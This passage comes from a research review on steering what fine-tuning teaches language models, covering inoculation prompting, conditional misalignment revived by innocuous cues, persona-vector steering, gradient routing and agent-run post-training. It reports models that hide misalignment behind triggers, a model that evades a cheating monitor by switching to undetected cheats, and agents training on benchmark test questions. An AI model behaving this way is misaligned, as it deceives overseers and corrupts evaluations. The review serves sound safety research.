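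They also estimated k for eight traits across four combinations of training answers and requests. In all 32 cases k was close to 1, dropping slightly when the effect was large, which means that nearly everything training changed with the request present also changed without it. This is evidence against the idea that the model ties what it learns to the request, because k should then be well below 1. But they tested only traits of tone, such as optimism and enthusiasm, in a single model, and they describe their theory as a sketch.

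It also fails in one of their main experiments. None of the requests made the base model Qwen2-7B cheat before training, so the formula with k near 1 predicts no protection, but the requests did protect the model. Perhaps the model learned what the requests meant early in training, after which the cheating answers were less surprising. Or perhaps it learned to cheat when asked, and k was small.

### The behaviour returns with the right cue

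If a model has tied a behaviour to a condition, some prompts should bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues found such prompts for their inoculated models. Models trained on insecure code with the request for malice behaved well with no system prompt or with one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. "You are evil" made them misaligned again, and so, to some degree, did "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code".

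In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues studied this systematically and named it *conditional misalignment*, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt shares some feature with the training data. They found it after inoculation and after two more ordinary precautions: diluting the bad data with good data, and training on good data afterwards.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Cue added to the questions | Misaligned answers with the cue |
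|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous and all of those for fish | 0% | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations | Below 0.4% | A request to answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful conversations | Near 0% | The same | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | A mention of preparing class materials | 7.1% |

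The fishing-trip figure is for a single question, and the others are averages over eight. None of the cues contains a request for anything bad, and the classroom cue came with a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The misbehaviour it triggered was unrelated to code. When asked about gender roles, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. The classroom cue's effect nearly disappeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

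Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the request for malice. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, especially when the prompt encouraged political incorrectness. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. So the inoculated models had learned something from the insecure code that ordinary testing didn't reveal.

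Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. A model trained on this mixture without inoculation said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When questions asked for the format without the system prompt, four models never gave the name and three gave it in at most 1% of answers. The persona persisted in one model, which the researchers left out of the later tests.

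Restoring the training request made the remaining models give the name nearly every time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back in a substantial share of answers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others give the name 90% of the time.

Surprise alone doesn't easily explain this. A request for an unexpected character gives a model little reason to expect Hitler in particular, so the models must still have had most of the persona to learn. They apparently learned it and tied it to the request, which became a stronger trigger than the answer format had been. The wording of the request affected how widely the persona spread. When the training prompt instead asked for a response that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, every model suppressed the persona, and only very similar prompts revived it. Dubiński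 and colleagues caution that two requests are too few to reveal a pattern.

Prompts that forbid the behaviour would be the most troubling for the clinic. If its doctors had inoculated the model against the outdated doses, a worried administrator could later add "Never recommend doses from the old protocol" to the system prompt, and this might make the model recommend those doses again. Nobody has tested the effect with facts such as doses, but in the persona experiment a similar prohibition was one of the things that brought the behaviour back.

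### What makes a cue work

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared two explanations for why some prompts trigger the behaviour, one based on their similarity in wording to the training request and the other on the model's internal state. If wording is the better explanation, a developer could list the likely triggers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of bad advice, covering medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security, with the usual request for malice in every training prompt. They tested each model under 18 system prompts.

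The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the training request. Less direct prompts, such as one about liking to give unusual tips, also raised the rate.

For each system prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's *hidden state*, the vector at one layer for the last token before the answer begins. They measured its cosine similarity to the average hidden state over the inoculated training examples. They also compared the wording of each prompt with that of the training request, using a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences as vectors. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly a prompt revived the behaviour, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

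| Behaviour and model | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The capitals experiment shows why text can mislead. Its test prompts included "Do not write in uppercase" and "Respond as a town crier calling news through the streets". Only the first is close in subject to the training request.

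These results suggest that a prompt revives the behaviour when it puts the model in roughly the state it was in during training, whatever the prompt's words mean to a person. They are only correlations, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody changed the hidden state directly to see whether the behaviour followed. The researchers also picked the layer with the highest correlation, which may make the measure look better than it is. Some of the prompts openly ask for bad advice, which could produce misaligned answers even if the model had learned no hidden behaviour. Still, a developer with access to a model's internals could use the measure to rank prompts for testing, though someone would first have to think of the prompts.

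### Which reading does the evidence favour?

The surprise account can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why a request for secure code revives misalignment. It also isn't enough to say that models attach whatever they learn to whatever prompt is present. The placebo was present in every training example, and the misalignment spread anyway. "You are Alice" was present in both runs of the German experiment, but it protected the model only when the prompt already predicted German.

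The two ideas are compatible if surprise determines how much there is to learn and the prompt influences where the model applies what it learns. If a request makes the training answers fully predictable, the model has almost nothing left to learn. If the answers are only partly predictable, the model still has something to learn, and gradient descent can tie what it learns to the request and to anything the model represents in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning as a general shift in behaviour plus tendencies tied to particular contexts, and argue that inoculation mainly reduces the general shift.

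The best evidence for this combined view comes from their experiments with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote a set of answers in response to the same request for obviously incorrect ones. The researchers discarded every answer that contained a word starting with "a", so that GPT-4.1 would have something to learn from its own answers. They then trained GPT-4.1 on each set, with the request in the prompt. GPT-4.1 should have assigned a higher probability to its own answers than to Qwen3-32B's.

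When the researchers later restored the request and asked unrelated questions, the model trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the one trained on Qwen's. Harmless and opposite variants of the request produced no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. In further tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment rose with the loss on the training answers, which reflects how surprising the answers remained given the request. The relation is loose, however, because training on their own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

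Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when the request was present. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the rate was 6.3% with the reasoning removed before training and 3.1% with it left in. The reasoning often includes an explanation of why the answer is wrong, for instance that the user wants it to be, and may work as a longer and more specific inoculation. But most of the drop from 18.4% occurred even with the reasoning removed, which suggests that the format of the answers matters as well.

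On balance, the evidence suggests that inoculated models usually learn some of the unwanted behaviour but show it only under certain conditions, which are not sharply defined. The exceptions are probably behaviours like brevity, which a model can already produce exactly as requested. Inoculated models therefore often pass the leakage test on ordinary questions but fail it when the prompt contains the right cue.

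Inoculation still reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's experiment with reinforcement learning on production coding tasks, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Those models wrote their own training answers and reasoned before each one, and both features reduced conditional misalignment in the trivia experiments. Exploiting a faulty test is also milder than adopting Hitler's persona, so the model may associate it less strongly with general malice. But Anthropic measured the reduction without the training request in the prompt. When its researchers rewrote finished episodes to include a request and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment persisted, especially when the model acted as an agent. Nobody has yet tested thoroughly for hidden triggers after full reinforcement learning.

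### Teaching the model where the condition ends

If the model has learned only roughly which prompts call for the unwanted trait, one remedy is to train it on examples of prompts that don't. Ordinary inoculation has no such examples, because every training prompt contains the request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* introduces *stratified inoculation*, which uses a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait: neutral instructions, unrelated text, statements that mean the opposite of the request, and direct negations of it. All the other examples get the request.

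The researchers tested this in six setups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one, the model was meant to learn conditional support for decisions from answers that also contained dangerous medical advice. Clean examples were only 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training run. In all six setups, the models then showed less of the unwanted trait than after ordinary inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three setups with harmful advice.

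Much of the gain came from leaving the request for bad behaviour out of the prompts for clean examples. When the researchers repeated the same clean examples just as often but added the request, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified version. This fits the conditional reading, since the two versions with repeated examples differed only in whether the model saw good behaviour when nobody had asked for bad behaviour.

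Someone still has to identify the clean examples. Mistakenly putting a flawed example among them increased leakage substantially, whereas mistakenly adding the request to a clean example did little harm. A cautious developer can therefore limit the clean set to examples that are almost certainly clean. Even a clean set of 1% of the data reduced leakage if the model saw it often enough. These laboratory experiments used one wanted and one unwanted trait and introduced errors at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss subtle cases consistently.

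The model still shows the unwanted trait when asked for it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* offers two ways to restrict the trait further. One, *backdoor dilution*, pairs some of the training examples that contain the request with clean answers, so that asking for the behaviour no longer reliably produces it. As the share of clean answers rose from zero to a half, the trait weakened roughly in proportion, but much of it remained.

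The other is to add a password, so that the training request asks for the unwanted behaviour only when the password is present. Further clean examples show good behaviour when the password is wrong or missing. Even the most effective wrong or altered password brought out much less of the behaviour than the correct one. A company could delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model. But the behaviour is still in the weights, and the researchers did not run an automated search for other prompts that might bring it out.

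### Replacing the request

A different remedy is to get rid of the sentence that becomes the trigger. The method in *Inoculation Adapters* first trains an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. It then freezes that adapter, attaches it to the model, and trains a second adapter on the mixed data:

during training: θ₀ + A_unwanted + A_task; at use: θ₀ + A_task

With the first adapter attached, the model already shows the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second adapter less towards it. Loss on the mixed data was lower at the start of training with the first adapter attached, as the surprise account predicts.

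Inoculation adapters can also deal with behaviour that no prompt can produce. In one experiment, a model was trained on French answers written in a cipher that it couldn't write when asked, with the goal of teaching it to answer in French without learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher, even though it saw no plain French during training. Adapters also kept a model from learning hate speech, where an inoculation prompt was of little use because the model had refused to write it on request.

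The basic adapter left fewer and much weaker surprising triggers than inoculation prompting did. Two variants add learned gates that vary how strongly the adapter acts on each token. Both preserved more of the wanted trait, but one allowed slightly more triggers and the other considerably more. Across nine setups, the adapters gave the best observed combinations of suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the uncertainty was too wide to tell how large the improvement was. The adapter also lacks the main attraction of inoculation prompting, because a developer must collect examples of the unwanted behaviour instead of describing it in a sentence.

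*Inoculation midtraining with learned neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) still puts a cue in the prompt, but the cue is a new token that the model learns during midtraining. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything*, later training on unsafe examples then uses this token as the condition. An invented token has an advantage over a sentence about evil or roleplaying because nobody is likely to type it by accident and it shares no words with ordinary instructions. But the method still ties the behaviour to the token, so a prompt that contains the token would probably bring the behaviour back.

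## Can words choose which part of a weight update is kept?

Inoculation changes the prompt or adds an adapter, then lets gradient descent determine the update. A more direct method would examine the update that each example produces and keep only the parts that fit a person's description. But an update is a list of up to billions of unlabeled numbers. *Interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work internally, offers a way to describe some parts of it in words.

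### Arithmetic and pirate speech

The single numbers in a hidden state, the vector that represents a token at one layer, seldom mean anything to a person, but some directions in the space of these vectors do. A hidden state might lie further along one direction when the text is about cooking, and further along another when it is sarcastic. Researchers call such directions *features*. A common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild every hidden state h from a few entries in a long list of directions:

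h ≈ Σ_i a_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and a_i is its activation, which is zero for most features at any given token. Another language model reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it.

Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) proposes using these labels to control training. Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, calls this approach *intentional design*. The essay's main example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

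To see what the text teaches, Goodfire gives each feature a score:

A_i = (1/T) Σ_t a_{i,t} ⟨d_i, g_t⟩

T is the number of tokens, a_{i,t} is the feature's activation at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at that token. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The inner product is negative when moving the hidden state along the feature's direction would lower the loss, so a negative score means that training favours the feature.

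Suppose the text has four tokens. A pirate feature has an activation of 2 at two of them, with inner products of −0.3 and −0.1, and is inactive at the others. Its score is (−0.6 − 0.2)/4 = −0.2. An addition feature is active at only one token, with an activation of 1 and an inner product of −0.4, so its score is −0.4/4 = −0.1. By this measure, training on the text promotes pirate speech twice as strongly as addition. In Goodfire's own example, training also favoured encouraging language and transitions that begin with "So", which have little to do with pirate speech or addition.

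If a user says, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate," a program could search the labels for pirate-related features, remove their contribution from the update and keep the rest. It might even reverse their contribution, so that pirate texts would train the model *not* to talk like a pirate. Goodfire also imagines a language model making this choice for every example, guided by a constitution. Constitutional AI used its principles to produce training data and rewards, whereas this constitution would determine what a model learns from each example.

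Goodfire calls its way of breaking down a gradient "somewhat hacky". One clear gap is that a feature inactive throughout the text scores zero, however strongly training pushes towards it, so the scores can miss a behaviour the model is only starting to learn. Goodfire also says that algorithms exist for learning the arithmetic without the pirate speech, but it gives no results from a model trained that way.

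### Why deletion fails

The obvious algorithm is to delete the pirate direction from the gradient before each update. If d has length 1, that means replacing g with

g′ = g − ⟨g, d⟩ d

According to Goodfire, this eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. The loss still falls whenever "Arrr" becomes more likely, and many different weight changes can do this. Gradient descent continues through the ones that the deletion doesn't block.

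*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion on a more harmful trait. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers that gave malicious advice, such as how to gradually undermine someone's sense of reality, and had another model score the fine-tuned model for "evil" from 0 to 100. After one pass through the data, it scored 90.0. When the researchers deleted the component of the gradient along an "evil" direction at every layer and token, it scored 89.6.

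Reversing the component worked far better than deleting it. Forcing every update to push away from the "evil" direction gave a score of 0.5. Forcing a push towards "evil" while training on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. The same manipulations along a random direction had no effect. So the direction influences whether the model acquires the trait, but the trait still develops without a push along it. Reversal isn't practical, however, because the model's answers became incoherent when training lasted more than one pass.

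Goodfire names four approaches as inspirations for its algorithms. One of them, *Patterning* (2026), starts from the generalisation a developer wants and works back to the training data that would produce it, for example by giving some data more weight. The others are preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing, which all intervene during training.

### Adding or removing a trait during training

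The "evil" direction in these experiments is a *persona vector*, a tool that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a description of a trait in ordinary language is enough to extract one automatically. A language model answers questions designed to bring out the trait, first with a prompt to show it and then with a prompt to show its opposite. Another model discards the answers that don't fit. The model that the developers want to train then reads both sets, and they subtract one average hidden state from the other:

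v = h̄_trait − h̄_opposite

This gives a vector for each layer, and the developers use the layer where adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most.

*Preventative steering* adds the vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning, with a strength ε, and leaves it out when the model is in use:

h′ = h + εv

This is inoculation with a vector in place of a sentence, and the reasoning behind it is the same.

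*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept instead of adding it. During training, the hidden states lose their component along the concept's direction:

h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩ v, with v scaled to length 1

Ablation resembles the failed deletion, but it acts on the model's computation rather than on the gradient. When developers delete a direction only from the gradient, the hidden states still carry the concept, and later layers can learn to rely on it more. With ablation, the later layers have to fit the data without it. The model could still learn to represent the concept along another direction, so the method depends on how completely v captures the concept. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier tests of methods like ablation and preventative steering mostly used small, artificial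 data sets with deliberately added correlations.

### Steering compared with inoculation prompting

Three measurements in Grant and colleagues' comparison of preventative steering and inoculation prompting suggest that the two methods work differently, though they look like versions of one idea. All three measurements come from the most strongly "evil" data.

| Defence during training | "Evil" score afterwards | Push towards "evil" at the start | Loss on the training answers at the start |
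|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 0.0122 | 3.70 |
| Steering with the "evil" vector | 33.3 | −0.0214 | 3.97 |
| Requests for evil in the prompts | 31.6 | 0.0023 | 3.36 |

The push is the average cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the hidden state. It is positive when training favours the trait. The requests brought the push close to zero and made the training answers less surprising, which fits the surprise account of inoculation. Steering with the vector reversed the push but made the answers more surprising than in ordinary training, so steering at this strength must protect the model in some other way.

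The link between loss and push is simple. Because steering adds εv at every token, the loss changes with the strength of steering as

dL/dε = Σ_t ⟨g_t, v⟩

A little steering makes the "evil" answers easier to predict, so the loss falls as ε rises to about 0.75. Above that, the vector adds more of the trait than the answers contain, so the loss rises and training pushes the weights away from the trait. The experiments in the table used an ε of 2.

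This also explains why steering can remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues continued training an already "evil" model on similar data. Steering left its score 61 points lower than ordinary training did, while inoculation made almost no difference. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of inoculation, because each example got one of three requests at random, and a single fixed request works better. But even single fixed requests lowered a mildly "evil" model's score by only about 9 points on average, compared with about 32 for steering.

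Neither method separated two lessons cleanly. Grant and colleagues wrote the "evil" answers in capital letters and treated the capitals as a harmless lesson that the model should still learn. Without a defence, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals, compared with 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation. They had set the strength of each method so that about half of the capitals would remain. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the "evil" behaviour but also blocked the capitals, which would be a poor trade-off if the harmless lesson were a useful skill such as arithmetic.

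The push at the start of training can predict which vectors will work. It correctly predicted that the "evil" vector would protect a model against learning sycophancy, but that a sycophancy vector wouldn't protect it against learning evil. There are exceptions. A vector for hallucination (making things up) reversed the push on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered the trait's score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, "evil" training with steering still produced a score of 55.8, compared with 0.9 for inoculation. When Grant and colleagues deleted the push along the vector during steering, the defence weakened but didn't disappear, so the push is only part of the explanation.

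Steering probably doesn't avoid the problem of hidden triggers either. Most of the remaining "evil" behaviour disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training, so some of what the model had learned was tied to the training context, as happens with inoculation prompts.

### Separate weights for the unwanted lesson

With steering and ablation, both lessons still end up in the same weights. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, divides the weights into a part to keep, θ_R, and a part to throw away, θ_F. The whole model makes the predictions, but a mask on the gradient determines which weights change. In its simplest form, the rule is

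- for flagged examples: θ_F ← θ_F − η ∇L, and θ_R stays the same
- for all other examples: both parts change as usual

After training, the developers delete θ_F and whatever it has learned.

The advantage of routing flagged bad examples, rather than leaving them out of training, lies in its effect on the bad examples that nobody flagged. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the flagged examples create features in θ_F that also help to predict similar, unflagged examples. The model then makes smaller errors on the unflagged examples, so θ_R is less likely to learn the same thing. They call this *absorption*.

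In one experiment, they trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They deleted the routed part, repaired the damage with a little ordinary training, and then retrained the model on two passages about virology. Its loss on other virology texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary text was 0.032 higher. The virology increase was still 0.171 when the 20 tokens were left out of the measurement, so routing those tokens had also captured knowledge of the broader topic.

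Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unwanted knowledge still leaks into the weights that remain. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unflagged. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unflagged tokens as they would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, a leakage of less than 1%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

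The same method removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as teaching it to a model that had never trained on articles about biology or related subjects. When a common method was used to suppress the knowledge after training instead, restoring it took only 13 million tokens. Routing slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

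The largest experiments so far come from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on number puzzles, where the model writes a solution and a program that tests it. The model can cheat by writing a test that anything would pass, by dropping the rule that each number must be used once, or by solving an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

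When the researchers used the monitor to penalise cheating, the model switched from writing empty tests to dropping the rule, which it did in about 26% of its answers. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the model was honest. When the researchers used the monitor for routing, flagged answers changed only a disposable adapter, while unflagged answers changed both that adapter and a permanent one. The model cheated in up to 38% of answers during training, but almost never did so after the disposable adapter was removed. In a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. With inoculation prompting or preventative steering, the model still cheated sometimes and solved fewer puzzles.

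This is a weaker test of absorption than it appears, because the cheats that the monitor couldn't detect never became common during training. The model was already earning full reward with empty tests, so training put little pressure on it to find other cheats. In some of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks with a much smaller model, the undetectable cheats did appear during training, and removing the adapter suppressed them too. But in those tasks they also used some reward penalties to keep the final model competent.

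In another experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and they flagged a fifth of those. They then told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, and it never did. The original model cheated on about 30% of them, as did a model trained only on honest records. This is the opposite of the usual result with inoculation, where a request brings the behaviour back. But the result comes from a single training run, and without the request, most methods led to too little cheating for the experiment to distinguish them. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that ignores such a request is failing to follow instructions.

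Routing can put useful skills in the disposable weights, and the model often did worse on the intended task than when trained with a reward penalty. Cheating that the monitor misses can also survive if it has too little in common with the cheating the monitor flags.

A learning instruction can control routing only if something turns the sentence into flags. A language model could read each example and flag the ones that fit the description, much as one identified the cheating in the programming records. Ward and colleagues haven't tested this use of language models in reinforcement learning. Flagging whole examples wouldn't help with the pirate texts, because the arithmetic would go into the disposable weights along with the pirate speech. The flags would have to apply to single tokens, as in the virology experiment, so that "Arrr" changes one set of weights and "12" changes the other. The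 clinic's doctors could try flagging the words that state an outdated dose in the same way.

### What Goodfire has shown since

Goodfire's essay claims that features reveal what data will teach a model, and that developers can use them to choose which of those lessons it learns. A team from the company tested both claims in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, and the results support the first much better than the second.

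Bhalla and colleagues studied Dolci, a public collection of paired answers for preference training. They measured how much more active groups of related features were in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen those features. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed, and 58% for behaviours specific to one kind of prompt. With the same method, they found that some of the data reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

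To block a lesson, the researchers compared filtering the data, inoculation prompting, steering and *reward shaping*. Reward shaping subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

The score s measures how strongly the answer y expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. A persona vector can supply s, so a written description of a trait can also influence training this way.

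In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no reliable improvement. The methods were much less precise at targeting one of several related habits. For example, blocking bold text also reduced tables, emojis and other formatting. Scores based on sparse autoencoder features reduced this other formatting less, but they also removed less of the targeted formatting.

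Bhalla and colleagues also tried to block four narrow behaviours, such as flattering users who ask about physics and inventing links on sensitive topics. The best method for each reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links. They think this is because their methods treat concepts as independent. Flattery about physics is closely related to flattery in general, which the model had learned before this stage.

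Learning instructions are often this narrow, so the limitation is serious. The experiments also don't carry out the original proposal, because they change rewards, data or hidden states instead of selecting labelled parts of each gradient. The closest published result to the pirate example is probably in *Shifting the Gradient*, whose lead author also works at Goodfire. Steering during training lowered a small Qwen model's pirate-speech score from 95.2 to 2.5. The score measures only pirate speech, so it doesn't show whether a model can keep the arithmetic.

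### Does training spoil the tools?

Developers may also want to use interpretability to check whether a finished model is safe, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A common objection to intentional design is that training with interpretability tools would make this check worthless. Suppose a *probe*, a small classifier that reads hidden states, detects deception, and training penalises the deception it detects. The model might become honest, or it might go on deceiving people with hidden states that the probe no longer recognises, leaving developers without a warning.

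There is some evidence for this concern. The reward penalty in the puzzle experiment had a similar effect, although the monitor in that experiment checked the model's output and not its hidden states. Bhalla and colleagues found a milder version of the effect with an interpretability tool. After they used a steering vector for refusal during training, the same vector had less influence on whether the model refused. Computing a new vector from the trained model only partly solved the problem. But when they steered on the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones, the vector kept more of its effect and the training worked better, so the damage depends on how developers use the tool.

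Goodfire replies that a probe can read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, the copy processes it, and the probe's output on the copy's hidden states becomes the reward. Training doesn't change the copy, so the model can't avoid detection by rearranging its own hidden states. Goodfire says that it used this method to reduce hallucinations, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

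That is encouraging, but the essay gives only the company's own summary of work it had not yet published. The model could also learn to write falsehoods that the copy doesn't recognise as false. A probe that still catches some hallucinations can't show how many it misses, so someone would have to check the answers against the facts.

Goodfire also suggests training with some tools and testing with others. The training tools have to run constantly, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A test before release happens once, so it could use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. No experiment supports this yet, and Goodfire describes all such solutions as hypothetical. It also concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training led a model to represent something in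 a way that violates this assumption, both sets of tools could miss it.

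## What if an AI system is told to run the training?

In Goodfire's proposals, as in the other methods so far, a person has to choose the technique and then write the inoculation request, extract the persona vector or decide which examples to flag. A person could instead state an aim in words and leave these choices to an AI agent, which would find or write the data, pick a training method and its settings, run the training, test the result and try again.

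With A for the agent, one attempt is

(D_I, U_I) = A(I, D), and then θ′ = U_I(θ, D_I)

The agent reads the instruction I and chooses the training set and the update rule. The learner does not receive the instruction, whereas GNM reads it while writing a document to memory.

The clinic's doctors might tell an agent, "Teach the model when our nurses called a surgeon, but not the doses they recommended." The agent could delete the doses, rewrite the calls or route the gradients from the words that state a dose. The agent may misread or disregard the instruction. Even if it does what the doctors wanted, the model may still learn the doses from the data.

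The instruction is an ordinary prompt to the agent running the training. Delegated training therefore controls what the trained model learns by controlling the agent's outputs.

### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave both roles to one model. Their method, SEAL, has the model read a passage C and write a *self-edit*, SE, which contains training text or settings for the training. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the self-edit and tests it on a task τ that goes with the passage:

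SE ~ p_θ(SE | C), then θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), then r = 1 if θ′ does better on τ than θ did, and 0 otherwise

SFT is ordinary fine-tuning. An outer loop discards the self-edits that earned no reward and trains the model to write more like those that did. SEAL is thus a form of meta-learning, like GNM, but its outer loop teaches the model to write better training data, and the update rule remains gradient descent.

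In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from encyclopedia passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages again. Its self-edits were lists of a passage's implications. In each of two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues sampled five self-edits for each of 50 passages and kept the best of the five.

| Training text | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
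|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could use. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is so narrow that the two are effectively tied, which is still a good result because GPT-4.1 is a much larger model.

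The second experiment used puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Here a model with a billion parameters wrote each self-edit by filling in set fields. It chose which kinds of extra examples to generate, such as rotated or resized grids, and set the step size, the number of passes and which tokens count towards the loss. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. With the examples only in its context window, the model solved none. But the test had just eight puzzles with five self-edits each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with settings tuned by hand.

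SEAL takes a lot of computation because every reward requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round on the passages needed 750 such trials and about six hours on two high-end GPUs. The model also gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages when Zweiger and colleagues updated it on one passage after another.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, while SEAL varies only data and settings. A more serious restriction for learning instructions is that SEAL needs a separate test for each passage, and the test questions would take the place of the instruction. If the clinic tested SEAL only on when to call a surgeon, the outer loop would favour self-edits that teach this, but it would not penalise a self-edit that also taught the old doses.

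### Agents asked to train a base model

SEAL's model could only fill in parts of a fixed procedure. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents almost complete freedom over *post-training*, the stages that turn a base model into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small base models, internet access, one GPU and ten hours, but no starting code or data. The prompt named one of seven benchmarks, such as one for school mathematics or medical conversations, and told the agent to train the model to excel at it.

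The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their own developers scored 51.1%. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models scored 18.1%, and only five agents did better. Much of the agents' improvement could therefore have come from a prompt. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, which a little fine-tuning can fix.

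The agents mostly kept to fine-tuning and spent their effort on data and settings. They did best on narrow targets. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google was building a general assistant, so the higher score doesn't mean the agent was better at post-training overall. The same agent also trained on BFCL's test questions in several other runs, apparently because the public data set stores them under the label "train".

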